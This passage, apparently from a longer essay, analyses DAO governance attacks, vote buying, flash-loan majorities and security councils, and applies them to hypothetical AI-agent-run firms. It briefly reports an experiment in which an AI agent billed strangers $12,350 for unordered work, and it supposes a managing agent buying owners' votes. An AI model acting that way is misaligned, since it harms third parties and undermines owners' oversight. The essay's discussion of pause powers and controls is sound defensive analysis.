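Arbitrum then dropped a rule that asked candidates to split their votes among enough people to fill every seat. Arbitrum DAO's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO’s Procedures* explains that candidates could evade the rule by buying votes anonymously, which put those who obeyed it at a disadvantage.

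Later that year blockful, a governance security company, reportedly paid 1.4 ETH for LobbyFi's votes in the election of Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes and veto harmful decisions. In *Governance Security*, blockful describes the purchase as a stress test and promises to resign the seat if elected. Delegates who still had votes to cast outvoted it. Some praised the test and wanted blockful on the council anyway. Entropy, a firm that works on Arbitrum's governance, replied that blockful had disqualified itself by risking the DAO's reputation in a live election.

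Neither purchase won a seat, but the second result is only mildly reassuring because blockful announced what it was doing while the other delegates could still respond. A hostile buyer would have no reason to announce it, and *DAO Decentralization* found that buyers could hide such deals from observers.

### Trading before a proposal

Some holders gain votes by buying tokens shortly before a decision, and these purchases are publicly recorded. In a working paper on the American Finance Association's website, Cong and colleagues looked for such trading around the time of 2,988 proposals from 216 DAOs between 2020 and 2024. They kept only the quarter of each DAO's proposals that drew the most votes.

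*The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) found that trading in a DAO's token rose 16.8 percent above its earlier level in the month before a proposal appeared. Trading rose 52.5 percent among the tenth of voters with the most votes and 17.9 percent among those with the fewest. The biggest voter on a proposal cast an average of 37.5 percent of the votes. Control of a majority also changed hands much more often just before votes, which suggests last-minute purchases.

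The biggest voters and the accounts that manage proposals seem to trade for different reasons. Before proposals, the biggest voters bought more than they sold, whether the price then rose or fell, and made no significant short-term profit, which suggests they wanted votes. The accounts that manage proposals, which probably belong to core team members, bought more only before proposals that raised the price. Over 15 days, their trades from the month before a proposal earned 9.5 percentage points more, relative to the market, than their trades from the month after. Cong and colleagues call this insider trading.

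They also found that the extra profit nearly disappeared on proposals that used delegation or quadratic voting, which counts the square root of a holder's tokens. But only about 1 percent of the proposals used quadratic voting, so the finding for quadratic voting is based on very few cases. Some of the recorded trades may also be transfers between one owner's accounts, and the paper urges caution about cause and effect.

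In an agent-run firm, the managing agent and its supplier would usually have information about a proposal before the owners did. The firm could bar the agent and the supplier from trading its shares or tokens until the proposal had been public for some time.

### For and against a market in votes

A token carries one vote however much its holder cares about the decision. Defenders of vote markets argue that payments make up for this by moving votes to the people with the most at stake, and that passive holders earn something from votes they would have wasted.

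Tribe DAO is probably Colebrander and Nave's best example of vote buying. In April 2022, a hacker took about $80 million from its lending pools. Holders voted to repay the victims and then narrowly reversed the decision. Two of the victims were other DAOs, Olympus and Frax, which had lost about $21 million between them. They offered Tribe's holders about 10 cents per token to support repayment, more than $9 million in all but less than half of what they stood to recover. The holders approved repayment in September. Many people would call that result just, but someone with a worse cause could have made the holders the same offer.

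A high bid reflects what the buyer stands to gain, not what everyone else stands to lose. The supplier in the earlier example could pay almost $2 million for votes on a worthless contract and still profit. The contract would cost the owners as much in total as it would bring the supplier, so together they could afford to match the offer. But each owner would have to contribute to a counteroffer that mainly benefits the others, and people who will not spend an hour reading a contract are unlikely to organize a counteroffer. A market in votes therefore favors a single party with a large gain over many owners with small losses.

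LobbyFi's prices were also a poor measure of how much buyers cared. When a proposal had a clear beneficiary, LobbyFi's team generally charged 1 percent of that party's expected gain. Sellers earned little. LobbyFi sold 5.2 ETH worth of votes at fixed prices in the first quarter of 2025, which Colebrander and Nave convert to a return of about 0.8 percent a year. That would be $16 a year on a $2,000 stake, one owner's share of the $100 million firm.

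Rented votes can also make a quorum misleading. If nobody bids enough in an auction, LobbyFi abstains, which still counts toward Arbitrum's quorum. Colebrander and Nave argue that a quorum counted in tokens may no longer reflect how much money the voters have at risk.

A better argument for tolerating these markets is that they are open. Arbitrum's delegates could discuss both purchases because they happened in public, and an unenforceable ban would push such purchases out of view. But Curve's experience suggests that an open market can grow until payment decides nearly every result.

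### Voting shares without owning the risk

Shareholders can also separate votes from risk. The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black popularized the term "empty voting" for casting more votes than one's economic stake would justify. In their best-known example, the hedge fund Perry owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals when Mylan, another drug company, agreed in 2004 to buy King at a high price. Perry bought almost 10 percent of Mylan and hedged the shares, so it could vote them without losing money if Mylan's price fell. Perry stood to gain from the deal even if Mylan overpaid. The companies abandoned the merger before Mylan's shareholders could vote.

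Borrowed shares can have the same effect, because the borrower usually gets the vote while the lender still bears the gains and losses. Cong and colleagues cite studies in which investors borrowed or bought shares before record dates to influence votes. In one, Susan Christoffersen and colleagues found in 2007 that lending peaked on the record date but the cost of borrowing barely rose, so votes changed hands for almost nothing. They saw this as potentially useful, since it could move votes to better-informed investors. Reena Aggarwal and colleagues found in 2015 that institutions often call back lent shares before a vote, so at least some lenders think their votes are worth keeping. Cong and colleagues point out that most such studies could not match investors' trades with their votes, which blockchain records make possible.

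Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, allow some vote sales. In *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), the court held that a deal is void if its purpose is to defraud or disenfranchise other shareholders, and that other deals must pass a test of fairness. A shareholder can therefore challenge a harmful deal, but must first find out about it and then pay for a lawsuit. Fábrega and colleagues write that vote buying is increasingly legal in shareholder voting and may well be legal in DAOs.

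### What the safeguards cost

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard. Arbitrum asks people to declare conflicts of interest on its forum before they vote, and those who repeatedly fail to do so can lose paid roles. The rule has little effect on an anonymous buyer with no role to lose. In *DAO Discussion*, one delegate asked who would trace the accounts behind a purchase, who would judge the evidence, and who would verify a buyer's claim to have no ties to a candidate, but had no answer. A firm with a register of named owners could investigate more easily, but its owners would give up some privacy and the firm would have to pay for identity checks.

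Stricter conflict rules can bar interested parties from voting, but they also exclude some well-informed voters. MakerDAO's delegates, for example, did better on proposals about tokens they had invested in. AGV, Arbitrum's gaming investment arm, proposed that if purchased votes decided who won a seat in its 2026 council elections, all token holders would vote again on whether to confirm the winner. This would leave ordinary voting unchanged and add about a week, but someone would have to know which votes were bought, and a buyer might buy votes in the second round too.

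Lock-ups tie up owners' savings, and at Curve they did not stop votes from being sold. They would work better if owners could not transfer locked votes to anyone else, but that would also prevent honest delegation. A firm could allow unpaid delegation and forbid paid transfers, though it would then need a way to detect the payments.

A secret ballot makes it hard for sellers to prove how they voted, so buyers have less reason to pay. Arbitrum's "shielded" elections hide votes until voting closes, then make them public. This can stop people from copying one another, but a buyer can still check a seller's vote a few days later. Entropy found that about as many large voters took part in shielded elections as in public ones, 44 compared with 41. The share of votes cast in the last 24 hours was higher in shielded elections, about 51 percent compared with 42, which leaves other voters less time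 to respond to a surprise.

Permanent secrecy would protect better against vote selling, but owners could no longer see how their delegates had voted. An agent-run firm could keep individual owners' votes secret and publish those of delegates, who would be subject to the conflict rules. This would still not prevent vote rental, in which the seller hands the vote itself to the buyer and so does not have to prove how it was cast.

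A firm can also compete with vote buyers by paying owners itself. ENS set aside up to 90,000 of its tokens for a 90-day trial that pays active delegates and the holders who choose them, however they vote. Paying every owner of the $100 million firm LobbyFi's 0.8 percent would cost $800,000 a year, though the money would stay with the owners. A single small reward may be enough to get owners to choose a delegate and keep one. Colebrander and Nave report that in a trial at Optimism, a network similar to Arbitrum, more than 83 percent of the wallets that delegated for a reward still had a delegate after the rewards ended.

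### When the firm has an interest in the vote

An agent-run firm has its own money, and some votes decide whether its managing agent gets a higher spending limit, a stricter reviewer or a replacement. The company that supplies the agent also has an interest in those votes.

Human managers have been accused of using company resources to win a vote. In 2002 Walter Hewlett, a director of Hewlett-Packard, sued to stop its merger with Compaq, alleging that managers had used the company's business with Deutsche Bank to win the bank's votes. A Delaware court said shareholders may sell their votes, but managers may not use company assets to buy them in a fiercely contested vote on such a merger unless they can show that this does not harm shareholders' voting rights. After a trial, the court found that Hewlett had not proved his allegation.

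In the trials of agent-run businesses described earlier, no agent bought its owners' votes. But none of those businesses had dispersed owners, so the trials offer no evidence on whether an agent would do it.

A firm can forbid the practice without waiting for such evidence. Its founding documents can ban any payment, discount or contract given in return for a vote, and require that any reward for taking part be the same whichever way an owner votes. Payment software can let the agent pay owners and delegates only dividends, fixed fees and approved rewards, and the independent reviewer can check the bank records for anything else. These controls do not cover the supplier's own money, so its contract should include the same ban and require it to disclose any payments to owners or delegates.

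## Protecting the treasury from borrowed and bought majorities

A ban on paid votes doesn't stop someone from borrowing or buying enough tokens to win a vote openly and use it to empty the treasury.

The first major theft from a DAO exploited a programming error and required no voting majority. The victim, an Ethereum investment fund called The DAO, raised about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, in spring 2016. Its members were to vote on which projects to finance. Members who disliked the decisions could leave with their share of the money, but the error let one person take out far more than that. On 17 June 2016, somebody used it to move about 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the fund, into a separate account.

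None of The DAO's owners had meant to allow the attacker's withdrawal, but under its published terms, the code overrode any description of it in words. An open letter in the attacker's name argued that this made the withdrawal legitimate, though nobody established who wrote it. An agent-run firm could create the same problem by putting its spending rules into software and telling owners that the software prevails. Its founding documents should state what the rules are for and who decides when the code and the stated purpose differ.

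The DAO's own rules kept the stolen ether locked for several weeks, which gave outsiders time to act. On 20 July, most of the people who ran the Ethereum network adopted new software that moved the fund's ether into a refund account, where holders could reclaim one ether for every 100 tokens. In an informal poll beforehand, about 87 percent of the ether voted was in favor, but those who voted held only around 5 percent of all ether. Those who objected to rewriting the ledger kept running the old version as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

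The DAO's owners could not have ordered this rescue. Their fund held about a seventh of all ether, so its loss mattered to everyone on the network, but smaller victims have seldom received such help.

### Majorities borrowed for one transaction

A flash loan is a blockchain loan taken and repaid within a single transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the whole transaction fails and the lender keeps the money. The lender therefore asks for no collateral and charges very little, so someone with little money can briefly hold tokens worth a great deal.

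In October 2020, B.Protocol, a service built on top of MakerDAO, used a flash loan to obtain about 13,000 of MakerDAO's voting tokens, worth around $7 million. It held them for only an instant, which was long enough to pass a proposal giving it access to MakerDAO's price data. Nobody lost money, but a hostile borrower could have used the same method to do harm. Within days, MakerDAO's token holders lengthened the delay before approved decisions took effect from 12 hours to 72, and they later adopted a new voting program that flash loans could not exploit.

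On 17 April 2022, an attacker briefly borrowed about $1 billion and used it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, which issued a digital dollar. The resulting loss was about $182 million, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). The attacker kept about $76 million of that. Much of the rest came from the collapse in value of Beanstalk's own tokens.

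Beanstalk's rules allowed a two-thirds majority to carry out an emergency proposal one day after its submission. The deciding votes came after this waiting period, so anyone who checked the tally during that day would have seen nothing alarming. The attacker then cast the votes and took the money in a single transaction, and returned nothing to Beanstalk. Beanstalk reopened in August with new money from investors, and a small group of signatories took over the execution of its decisions.

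An earlier record date would have stopped both votes. A flash loan must be repaid within the same transaction, so if a DAO counts holdings at an earlier moment, tokens borrowed at the time of the vote don't count. To hold tokens on the record date and vote them later, a borrower would have to keep the loan open, which no flash lender permits. Someone could still gain votes by taking an ordinary loan against collateral or by buying tokens.

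The choice of record date also affects the defenders. If a DAO counts holdings when a proposal is published, an attacker can buy tokens quietly the week before, and other owners cannot add to their votes after reading the proposal. If the record date falls several days after publication, both sides can gather votes. That favors the defenders as long as somebody alerts them, because together they usually own far more tokens than the attacker.

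### Majorities bought on the market

Build Finance, a small DAO that financed software projects, lost control of its token in February 2022. Someone with enough votes passed a proposal that gave them the power to create new tokens, and too few holders voted against it to stop it. The attacker created more than a million tokens, sold them for other assets, and also took other holdings of the DAO, for a total of about $470,000. The price the attacker paid for the votes never became public. The project could not veto the decision or undo it afterwards. Like many DAOs, it also had no fixed limit on new tokens.

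People disagreed about whether Compound, a lending service, was attacked in July 2024. That month, a group of token holders called the Golden Boys, led by an investor known only as Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 of the treasury's COMP tokens, then worth about $24 million, into an investment product that the group had designed and would control. Two earlier attempts had failed, but the third passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Opponents could have defeated it with another $2.3 million worth of tokens.

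Critics called the vote a raid on the treasury. Humpy denied this and presented the plan as a way for COMP holders to earn income from their tokens. The group had followed the voting rules, and holders are entitled to buy tokens and vote them. The proposal looked like a raid because the winners would control money that belonged to all holders.

The two sides settled before the transfer took effect. Humpy agreed to withdraw the proposal, and in return Compound's community took up a plan to pay 30 percent of the service's reserves each year to holders who staked their tokens. The treasury lost nothing, but the settlement rewarded the group for backing down, which could encourage others to try the same thing.

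The attack on BonkDAO in July 2026 was less ambiguous. BonkDAO manages a treasury for BONK, a joke currency on the Solana blockchain with a market value of about $400 million at the time. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) reports that an attacker acquired 1.003 percent of all BONK, worth about $4.09 million, which was just over the 1 percent needed to approve a proposal. Other holders cast about 710 million BONK, worth roughly $3,300, against the attacker's proposal. When voting ended, nearly the whole treasury, about $20.5 million, went to the attacker's address. The attacker then withdrew the BONK used for voting and could resell it.

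BonkDAO had no delay between the end of a vote and the payment. The proposal was public for six days, and its effect was clear from the text. Hypernative sells monitoring services, so it has a commercial reason to stress that nobody was watching, but the vote tally supports the point.

A similar proposal earlier in 2026 failed because it was spotted early. It concerned hyUSD, a Reserve Protocol product that had been dormant for more than a year. The developers, who were Hypernative customers, received an alert as soon as the proposal appeared and warned holders in a group chat. Holders staked enough tokens against the proposal to outweigh the attacker, who withdrew within 24 hours. The product held only about $80,000, excluding the tokens staked on it.

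### Votes that hardly anyone had claimed

Term Finance, a lending service on Ethereum, lost about $8.5 million on 23 August 2026, when an attacker took money from six investment vaults. Each vault pooled customers' money and had its own small DAO. Depositors could register to vote on changes to their vault, but almost none had. In the vault that BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) examines, the attacker obtained about 91 percent of the registered votes for half an ether.

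Half an ether was worth about $1,200 on the day of the theft. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), a summary of a news article, puts the cost of the votes at $951. The difference is small compared with the loss, since the main vault alone lost 2,842 ether, more than 5,600 times the half ether staked in it.

Accounts differ on why such a small holding was enough. BlockSec, a security company, describes an ordinary vote whose quorum was a percentage of registered tokens, so very few votes were needed because almost nobody had registered. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, describes a veto vote, in which a proposal goes ahead unless depositors object. On that account, the attacker held just 0.017 percent of the main vault's shares and needed no majority. Sawinyh also asks why a stranger could make such a proposal, when the vault's usual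 manager had made all four earlier ones. On both accounts, the attack succeeded because depositors did not respond.

Term had a seven-day delay, and depositors could veto a change before it took effect. The main proposal was public for six days, and nobody vetoed it. Five others had a row of dots for a title and no description, and nobody objected to those either. Sawinyh found that a proposal could also switch off its own delay. BlockSec adds that nobody could cancel a proposal once it had passed.

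The theft was harder to see afterwards because the vault's books recorded the missing ether as a loan, so the vault continued to report about 2,926 ether that it no longer had. DefiLlama's figure for Term's vaults fell by only about $450,000 that day. A dashboard based on an agent-run firm's own accounts could mislead its owners in the same way, which is another reason to check the accounts against bank records.

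The attack on Neutron, a blockchain in the Cosmos family of connected networks, came a month later. Neutron had been in maintenance mode since June. The attacker spent about $20,200 on its tokens and won a vote that handed over two applications, Astroport and Drop. *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) puts the losses at $4.9 million for Astroport and $4.4 million for Drop, and the total at $9.5 million. The proposal was titled "AI Agent Takeover", but the published accounts give no sign that an AI agent took part.

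Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) reports that the attacker staked the tokens that decided an expedited vote 12 minutes before it closed. An earlier record date would have excluded those tokens. The attacker could have bought them sooner, perhaps for no more money, but other holders would then have had more time to notice.

Most of the money never left the Cosmos networks. Neutron's validators, the companies and individuals who operate it, paused the network and trapped an estimated $5 million. The attacker had moved some of the assets to a neighboring network, the Cosmos Hub, whose validators then halted it too. About $1.8 million had already reached Ethereum. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the Hub's validators moved about 1.73 million of its ATOM tokens from the attacker's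 wallet to one that several of the validator companies control jointly. Whale Alert's summary gives the figure as 1.23 million.

This rescue disrupted people who had nothing to do with the attack. The Cosmos Hub was not at fault, but it was offline for nearly 25 hours, and nobody could use it to make a payment. The recovered money also depended on the good faith of the companies holding it. Holders can have this kind of protection only if they accept that a few operators can stop everyone's transactions and empty an account.

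The attack on Hifi Finance, another lending service, is the least certain of the 2026 cases. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relies on one blockchain researcher, known as Spreek, who said in October that a last-minute vote gave an attacker control of the DAO. The attacker then created 25 million governance tokens, and about $1 million of customers' collateral moved out. The cost of the votes is not public. If Spreek is right, Hifi's voters let an attacker create tokens at will, as Build Finance's voters had four years earlier.

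### What the votes cost and what they controlled

| Case | Votes used | Assets within reach | Taken | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakerDAO, 2020 | About $7 million, borrowed | Access to price data | No money | Nothing to recover |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | About $1 billion, borrowed | About $182 million | About $182 million lost, of which the attacker kept $76 million | None from the attacker |
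| Build Finance, 2022 | Not public | About $470,000 | About $470,000 | None |
| Compound, 2024 | Tokens worth about $33 million | $24 million | None | Proposal withdrawn in a settlement |
| BonkDAO, 2026 | $4.09 million, later withdrawn | $20.5 million | $20.5 million | None reported |
| Term Finance, 2026 | $951 to about $1,200 | About $12.5 million in all vaults | About $8.5 million | None reported |
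| Neutron, 2026 | About $20,200 | $9.5 million | $1.8 million | Most of the rest, by halting two networks |
| Hifi Finance, 2026 | Not public | Not public | About $1 million | None reported |

The danger rises when the assets a vote controls are worth far more than the votes needed to win it. If the assets are worth more than the market value of the winning votes, an attacker who takes everything profits even if the votes become worthless afterwards. The assets were worth five times as much as the winning votes at BonkDAO and about 470 times as much at Neutron. The Block mentions a proposal at Moonwell, another lending service, in which about $1,800 of tokens threatened $1.08 million, a ratio of 600.

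A ratio below one does not make a DAO safe, because an attacker can resell the votes. The attack is still profitable if the votes resell for more than *C* − *A* after trading costs. The winning votes at Compound were worth about $33 million, and the proposal would have moved $24 million. Some of those votes came from holders who simply supported the plan, but if one buyer had bought them all to steal the money, the buyer would have profited by reselling them for more than $9 million. Attackers have also been willing to commit large sums. Bitcoinist reports that whoever took about $1.58 million from the Token of Power protocol in June 2026 funded the attack with 662 ether, which was worth about as much as the loss at ether's price two months later.

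When a treasury consists of the DAO's own token, the token's price does not affect the ratio of the treasury's value to the value of the votes needed to take it. BonkDAO's treasury held about 5 percent of all BONK, and 1 percent was enough to pass a proposal, so the treasury was worth about five times the required votes at any price. The DAO would have had to raise its threshold to 5 percent to make the two equal. But the holders who opposed the theft together had less than a thousandth of a percent of the supply, so a 5 percent threshold might also have blocked ordinary decisions.

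At Term, Neutron and Hifi, the assets at risk belonged largely to customers, which helps explain the extreme ratios. A governance token's price reflects what investors expect to earn from the DAO, so it can be close to zero while customers still have millions on deposit. Similarly, if an agent-run firm holds customers' deposits or prepayments, its shares could be nearly worthless but still carry control over a large sum of other people's money.

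### The DAOs that nobody has taken

These cases are not a fair sample of DAOs. Neutron was in maintenance mode, hyUSD was dormant, and Build Finance was tiny. Thousands of DAOs have never suffered a known takeover, although many of them have nothing worth stealing.

Large DAOs show that the ratio of assets to votes is only a warning sign. Uniswap's UNIfication vote disposed of about $590 million of UNI from the treasury, while the tokens needed for a quorum were worth only $236 million. An attacker with only the quorum would still have lost, because holders cast more than three times that many votes on such an important proposal. The attacker would also have had to buy a large amount of UNI without driving up the price, and then sustain the plan through weeks of public discussion. Other large DAOs do not rely on turnout alone. In 2024, ENS holders gave a council temporary power to cancel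 malicious proposals, because the treasury was worth more than the tokens usually voted.

An active business is not enough to protect a DAO whose voters are absent. Term was launching new products in the same month as the attack, and BONK was widely traded, but in both cases the voters were not participating. An agent-run firm could easily be in the same position, with an agent that serves customers constantly and owners who have not voted in years.

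The published cases also leave out some failures, because attempts that fail quietly seldom make the news and a takeover may look like an ordinary change of management. White's *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* describes a possible takeover of this kind. Abracadabra, which issued a digital dollar, had lost more than $20 million to thieves since 2024. In June 2026, a vote with few participants handed the project to a new group that promised to revive it. The next month, wallets under the project's control moved about $8.3 million of treasury assets without explanation. Two wallets voted on the later proposal to close the project, which did not mention this money. One commentator called the transfers looting, but nobody has established where the money went or why. If it was looting, the group got control by promising to help, and any count of governance attacks would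 miss the $8.3 million.

### Buying control of a listed company

Control of a listed company costs much more, mainly because more of its owners vote. Suppose a buyer acquires a fraction *x* of the shares, taking them equally from owners who vote and owners who don't, and that a fraction *t* of the remaining shares votes against the buyer. The buyer wins if *x* is greater than *t*(1 − *x*), which means that

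*x* > *t* / (1 + *t*).

At the median DAO's turnout of 4.3 percent, the buyer needs just over 4 percent of the tokens. If 28 percent vote, as US retail shareholders did in 2025, the buyer needs about 22 percent. At the 62 percent turnout for all US shareholders, the buyer needs 38 percent. For a firm worth $100 million, the buyer would spend about $4 million at the lowest of these turnouts and $38 million at the highest, before the purchases push up the price.

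The buyer also has to act in public. In the United States, an investor who passes 5 percent of a listed company generally has to disclose it within days. The price then tends to rise, other bidders may appear, and the board can act to dilute the buyer's stake. The purchase can take months, compared with minutes at Neutron.

A bought majority also gives the buyer less power in a company than in a DAO. Shareholders can't vote to send the company's cash to one of themselves, and directors who sent it would break their legal duties to the company. To get the cash, the buyer would have to replace the board and then persuade the new directors to risk a lawsuit.

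Some companies have assets worth more than their votes, and buyers look for them. In early 2023 Jounce Therapeutics, a US biotechnology company, had more cash than the market value of all its shares. Concentra Biosciences, which the investment firm Tang Capital controlled, bought it for $1.85 a share in cash plus a right to part of any later proceeds. Concentra no doubt expected a profit, but it had to make an offer to every shareholder and get the board's agreement, whereas a buyer in the same position at BonkDAO could take the money without doing either.

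### A small firm with tradable stakes

A small agent-run firm might have none of these protections in practice. Its stakes could trade cheaply as tokens, with anonymous buyers. Its rules could let owners instruct the agent directly by vote, including to make payments. A human finance director would probably hesitate before sending the whole treasury to a stranger, even if owners had voted for it. An agent might do the same, but it might also treat a valid vote as sufficient authority.

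Suppose the $100 million firm with 50,000 equal owners has $10 million in the bank. If turnout were as low as in DAOs, a buyer could win a vote with about $4 million of shares and take the $10 million. The theft would still be profitable at higher turnout. If 28 percent of the other shares voted, the buyer would need $22 million of shares, but would bear only 22 percent of the loss, or about $2.2 million, plus the cost of trading the shares. Even a large owner can profit from such a theft as long as a vote can move all the money.

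The firm can limit how much money a single vote can move. If the limit were $500,000 and votes on spending had to be at least a month apart, a buyer who paid $4.1 million for shares would need nine successful votes to recover the price if the shares became worthless. The other owners would have at least eight months between the first payment and the ninth to notice. The limit would also slow large purchases that the owners wanted, so the firm could allow bigger payments with a higher quorum and a longer wait. Customers' money should be in a separate account that no vote of the owners can move.

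The quorum should be a share of all stakes, not only of those registered to vote. BlockSec recommended such a fixed floor after the Term attack. It prevents a buyer from spending $1,000 to win an election in which almost no one else votes. But as BonkDAO found, a low floor still lets a buyer win, and a high one can stop the firm from deciding anything.

Locking voters' shares for some time after a vote would also raise the cost of an attack, as in Han and colleagues' model, but it would not have been enough at BonkDAO. Even if a lock-up had made the attacker's $4.09 million of tokens worthless, the attacker would still have been about $16 million ahead on paper. Locks work best with a limit on payments, which reduces what an attacker can gain.

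Somebody also has to read each proposal before it takes effect. Checking proposals is expensive, and an expert interviewed by Fortune (2023) after the Tornado Cash attack said that the industry had no established practice of auditing them. An agent-run firm could give the job to its independent reviewer. A program can catch some warning signs, such as a first-time proposer, a blank description, or a payment to an account the firm has never used. Almost all of BonkDAO's treasury went to such an account. An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. *Legitimate Overrides*, a study of emergency interventions, found that security councils contained an attack in a median of about 90 minutes, while token-holder votes took days.

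None of this would stop a buyer who leaves the treasury alone and uses the votes to change the agent's instructions. The agent could then buy supplies from the buyer's other companies at inflated prices, in payments small enough to stay under every limit. Berle and Means worried about this kind of self-dealing, which would be much harder to spot than an emptied treasury. The firm could require a majority of the other owners to approve any contract with someone who holds more than, say, 5 percent. To enforce that rule, it would have to know who its owners are and which companies they control.

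## Stopping a bad decision or leaving

After a harmful decision passes, owners can still stop it or withdraw their money before it takes effect. Both options require a delay between the vote and the decision taking effect. Stopping the decision also requires someone who notices the problem and someone with the power to act, while withdrawing requires a firm with assets it can pay out.

### Who is watching during the delay

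In August 2026, the exchange Binance said its security team had found a suspicious proposal in a DAO with a treasury of about $1.2 million. Fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect. Crowdfund Insider's *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* reports that Binance alerted the project's team and urged it to gather votes. Binance also contacted other exchanges, which suspended deposits of the token so that a thief could not sell it there. Holders voted the proposal down, and the treasury lost nothing.

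It is unclear who would have noticed the proposal if Binance had not. The project's team learned of it from Binance, which said that outside security firms had missed it. A holder might have read it in the last two days, but proposals at Term Finance and BonkDAO were public for six days and too few holders responded. Binance has not named the DAO, so outsiders cannot check its account. Binance had a reason to look that most observers lack, because its customers trade such tokens. If stakes in an agent-run firm do not trade on an exchange, no exchange will be watching the firm's votes.

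Spotting a raid also takes judgment, because the proposal may come with a sensible explanation. In June 2026, somebody proposed moving a DAO's entire holdings of two tokens to a separate wallet to buy back the DAO's own token and revive a project that had "gone quiet". Tally's *Transfer treasury to buyback wallet* (2026) shows 92 million votes in favor, more than twice the quorum, and 139 million against. The proposer may have been sincere, but if the opponents had missed the vote, the tokens would have left the treasury with only a promise about how they would be used.

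In both cases, holders acted while voting was still open. A timelock gives them more time after the vote, but this helps only if somebody can still cancel the decision or holders can withdraw their money. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets a three-day wait for treasury decisions. Software changes wait eight days on Arbitrum and then, after a message has passed to Ethereum, three more days there, partly so that users who object can withdraw first.

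Arbitrum also extends voting if a proposal reaches quorum in the last two days, so that voting stays open for at least two more days. This makes a last-minute surprise harder, but it doesn't help if the proposal reached quorum earlier and late votes change the result.

An agent-run firm that relies on its independent reviewer to read every proposal could occasionally submit a harmless but suspicious-looking one, without warning the reviewer, and measure how long the reviewer takes to respond.

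### Twelve people who can act at once

A guardian is a small group with power to pause or veto decisions, and many DAOs call theirs a security council. Arbitrum's has 12 members, and nine must approve any action. In a security emergency, they can change the network's software with no delay but must publish a report afterwards. They can also approve routine upgrades without a token-holder vote, but these upgrades still go through the waiting periods.

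Holders elect six members each year to two-year terms. Voting takes three weeks. Votes cast in the first week count in full, and votes cast later count for steadily less, reaching zero at the close. A vote cast a week before the close therefore counts half. This discourages last-minute surprises. Arbitrum's constitution also advises against electing more than three people from one organization, because four members acting together could block any action that needs nine.

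Holders can remove a member early if five-sixths of all votes cast are in favor, and if votes in favor and abstentions together make up at least 10 percent of all eligible tokens. Nine council members can also remove a colleague. But holders need only a simple majority to abolish the whole council, as long as the vote meets the quorum for constitutional changes. That quorum is between 150 and 450 million tokens, depending on how many tokens holders have delegated.

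The council used its emergency powers on 21 April 2026, after a theft from Kelp DAO, a service that issues tokens backed by ether. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) reports that the council froze about 30,766 ether held by the attacker, worth roughly $70 million, and left its release to a vote. Commenters on Arbitrum's forum mostly praised the decision. But one pointed out that the council had moved ether without its holder's consent, and several asked the council to publish rules on when it may do so and who may request it.

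Releasing the ether took much longer than freezing it. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* notes that the first successful poll was only the second of many steps. People who had won terrorism judgments against North Korea claimed the ether as compensation. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* reports that a court order of 1 May restricted the DAO from moving it. The Defiant reports that the court later let a vote go ahead.

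A month after the freeze, the council had to repair a fault in one of Arbitrum's own timelocks. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) of 24 May, the council finished less than three days after the Arbitrum Foundation alerted it, and no funds were at risk. The repair would have taken at least 42 days through the ordinary process.

ENS gives its council much less power. ENS DAO's *Renewal of the Security Council* (2026) describes a council of eight members, any four of whom can cancel a malicious proposal during the timelock. The council cannot propose anything, move money or change the software. No four members live under the same legal jurisdiction, so no single government could compel enough of them to act. The listed grounds for canceling include approval by voters with a financial incentive to act against the DAO, so in principle the council could cancel a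 decision that somebody had won by buying votes.

A council like ENS's could protect an agent-run firm's treasury from a hostile vote, but it could not stop the managing agent, because the agent's daily decisions never go to a vote. The firm needs a guardian who can pause the agent. A pause can also do damage, because suppliers still expect payment and food still spoils. Someone must therefore be ready to run the business in the meantime.

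### Twenty-seven days of decisions

A spending proposal at Arbitrum takes at least 27 days: an optional but recommended seven-day poll, three days before the record date, 14 days of voting and three days of waiting. A change to the software or the constitution takes at least 42 days.

Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, made dozens of decisions a day, according to the shop's essay written in Luna's voice. Even at two dozen a day, Luna would have made about 650 decisions in the 27 days and about 1,000 in the 42 days. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, seven agents sent 2,797 emails in 72 hours. At that rate, each agent would have sent an average of about 3,600 emails in 27 days. These comparisons are rough, because nobody has verified Luna's figure and an email is not always a decision.

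The experiment's length is a firmer comparison, because it lasted 72 hours, the same as the wait at Arbitrum between submitting a proposal and the start of voting. In that time, one agent billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Under Arbitrum's rules, owners who submitted a proposal objecting to the first invoice could not have started voting on it before the experiment ended.

The decisions that owners could stop in advance are therefore the ones that can wait.

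| Decision | Who could stop it beforehand | What owners could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the mission, or signing a long lease | Owners, by a vote | Try to reverse it, perhaps at high cost |
| A large order, such as Luna's surplus candles | A reviewer, if big orders must wait a day | Lower the limit on orders |
| Dismissing a worker | A human manager who checks each case | Compensate or rehire the worker |
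| A refund above a fixed sum | Payment software | Check the total each month |
| A false statement to a supplier | Usually nobody | Correct it, and change the instructions or the agent |

If two of the 650 decisions went to a vote, the owners would review the other 648 only afterwards, through a sample or a summary. They could still shape those decisions by setting instructions and limits in advance. A faster voting cycle would help a little, but even a three-day vote would be too slow for most of the decisions in the table, and owners would have less time to notice a bad proposal.

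### What a spending limit can save

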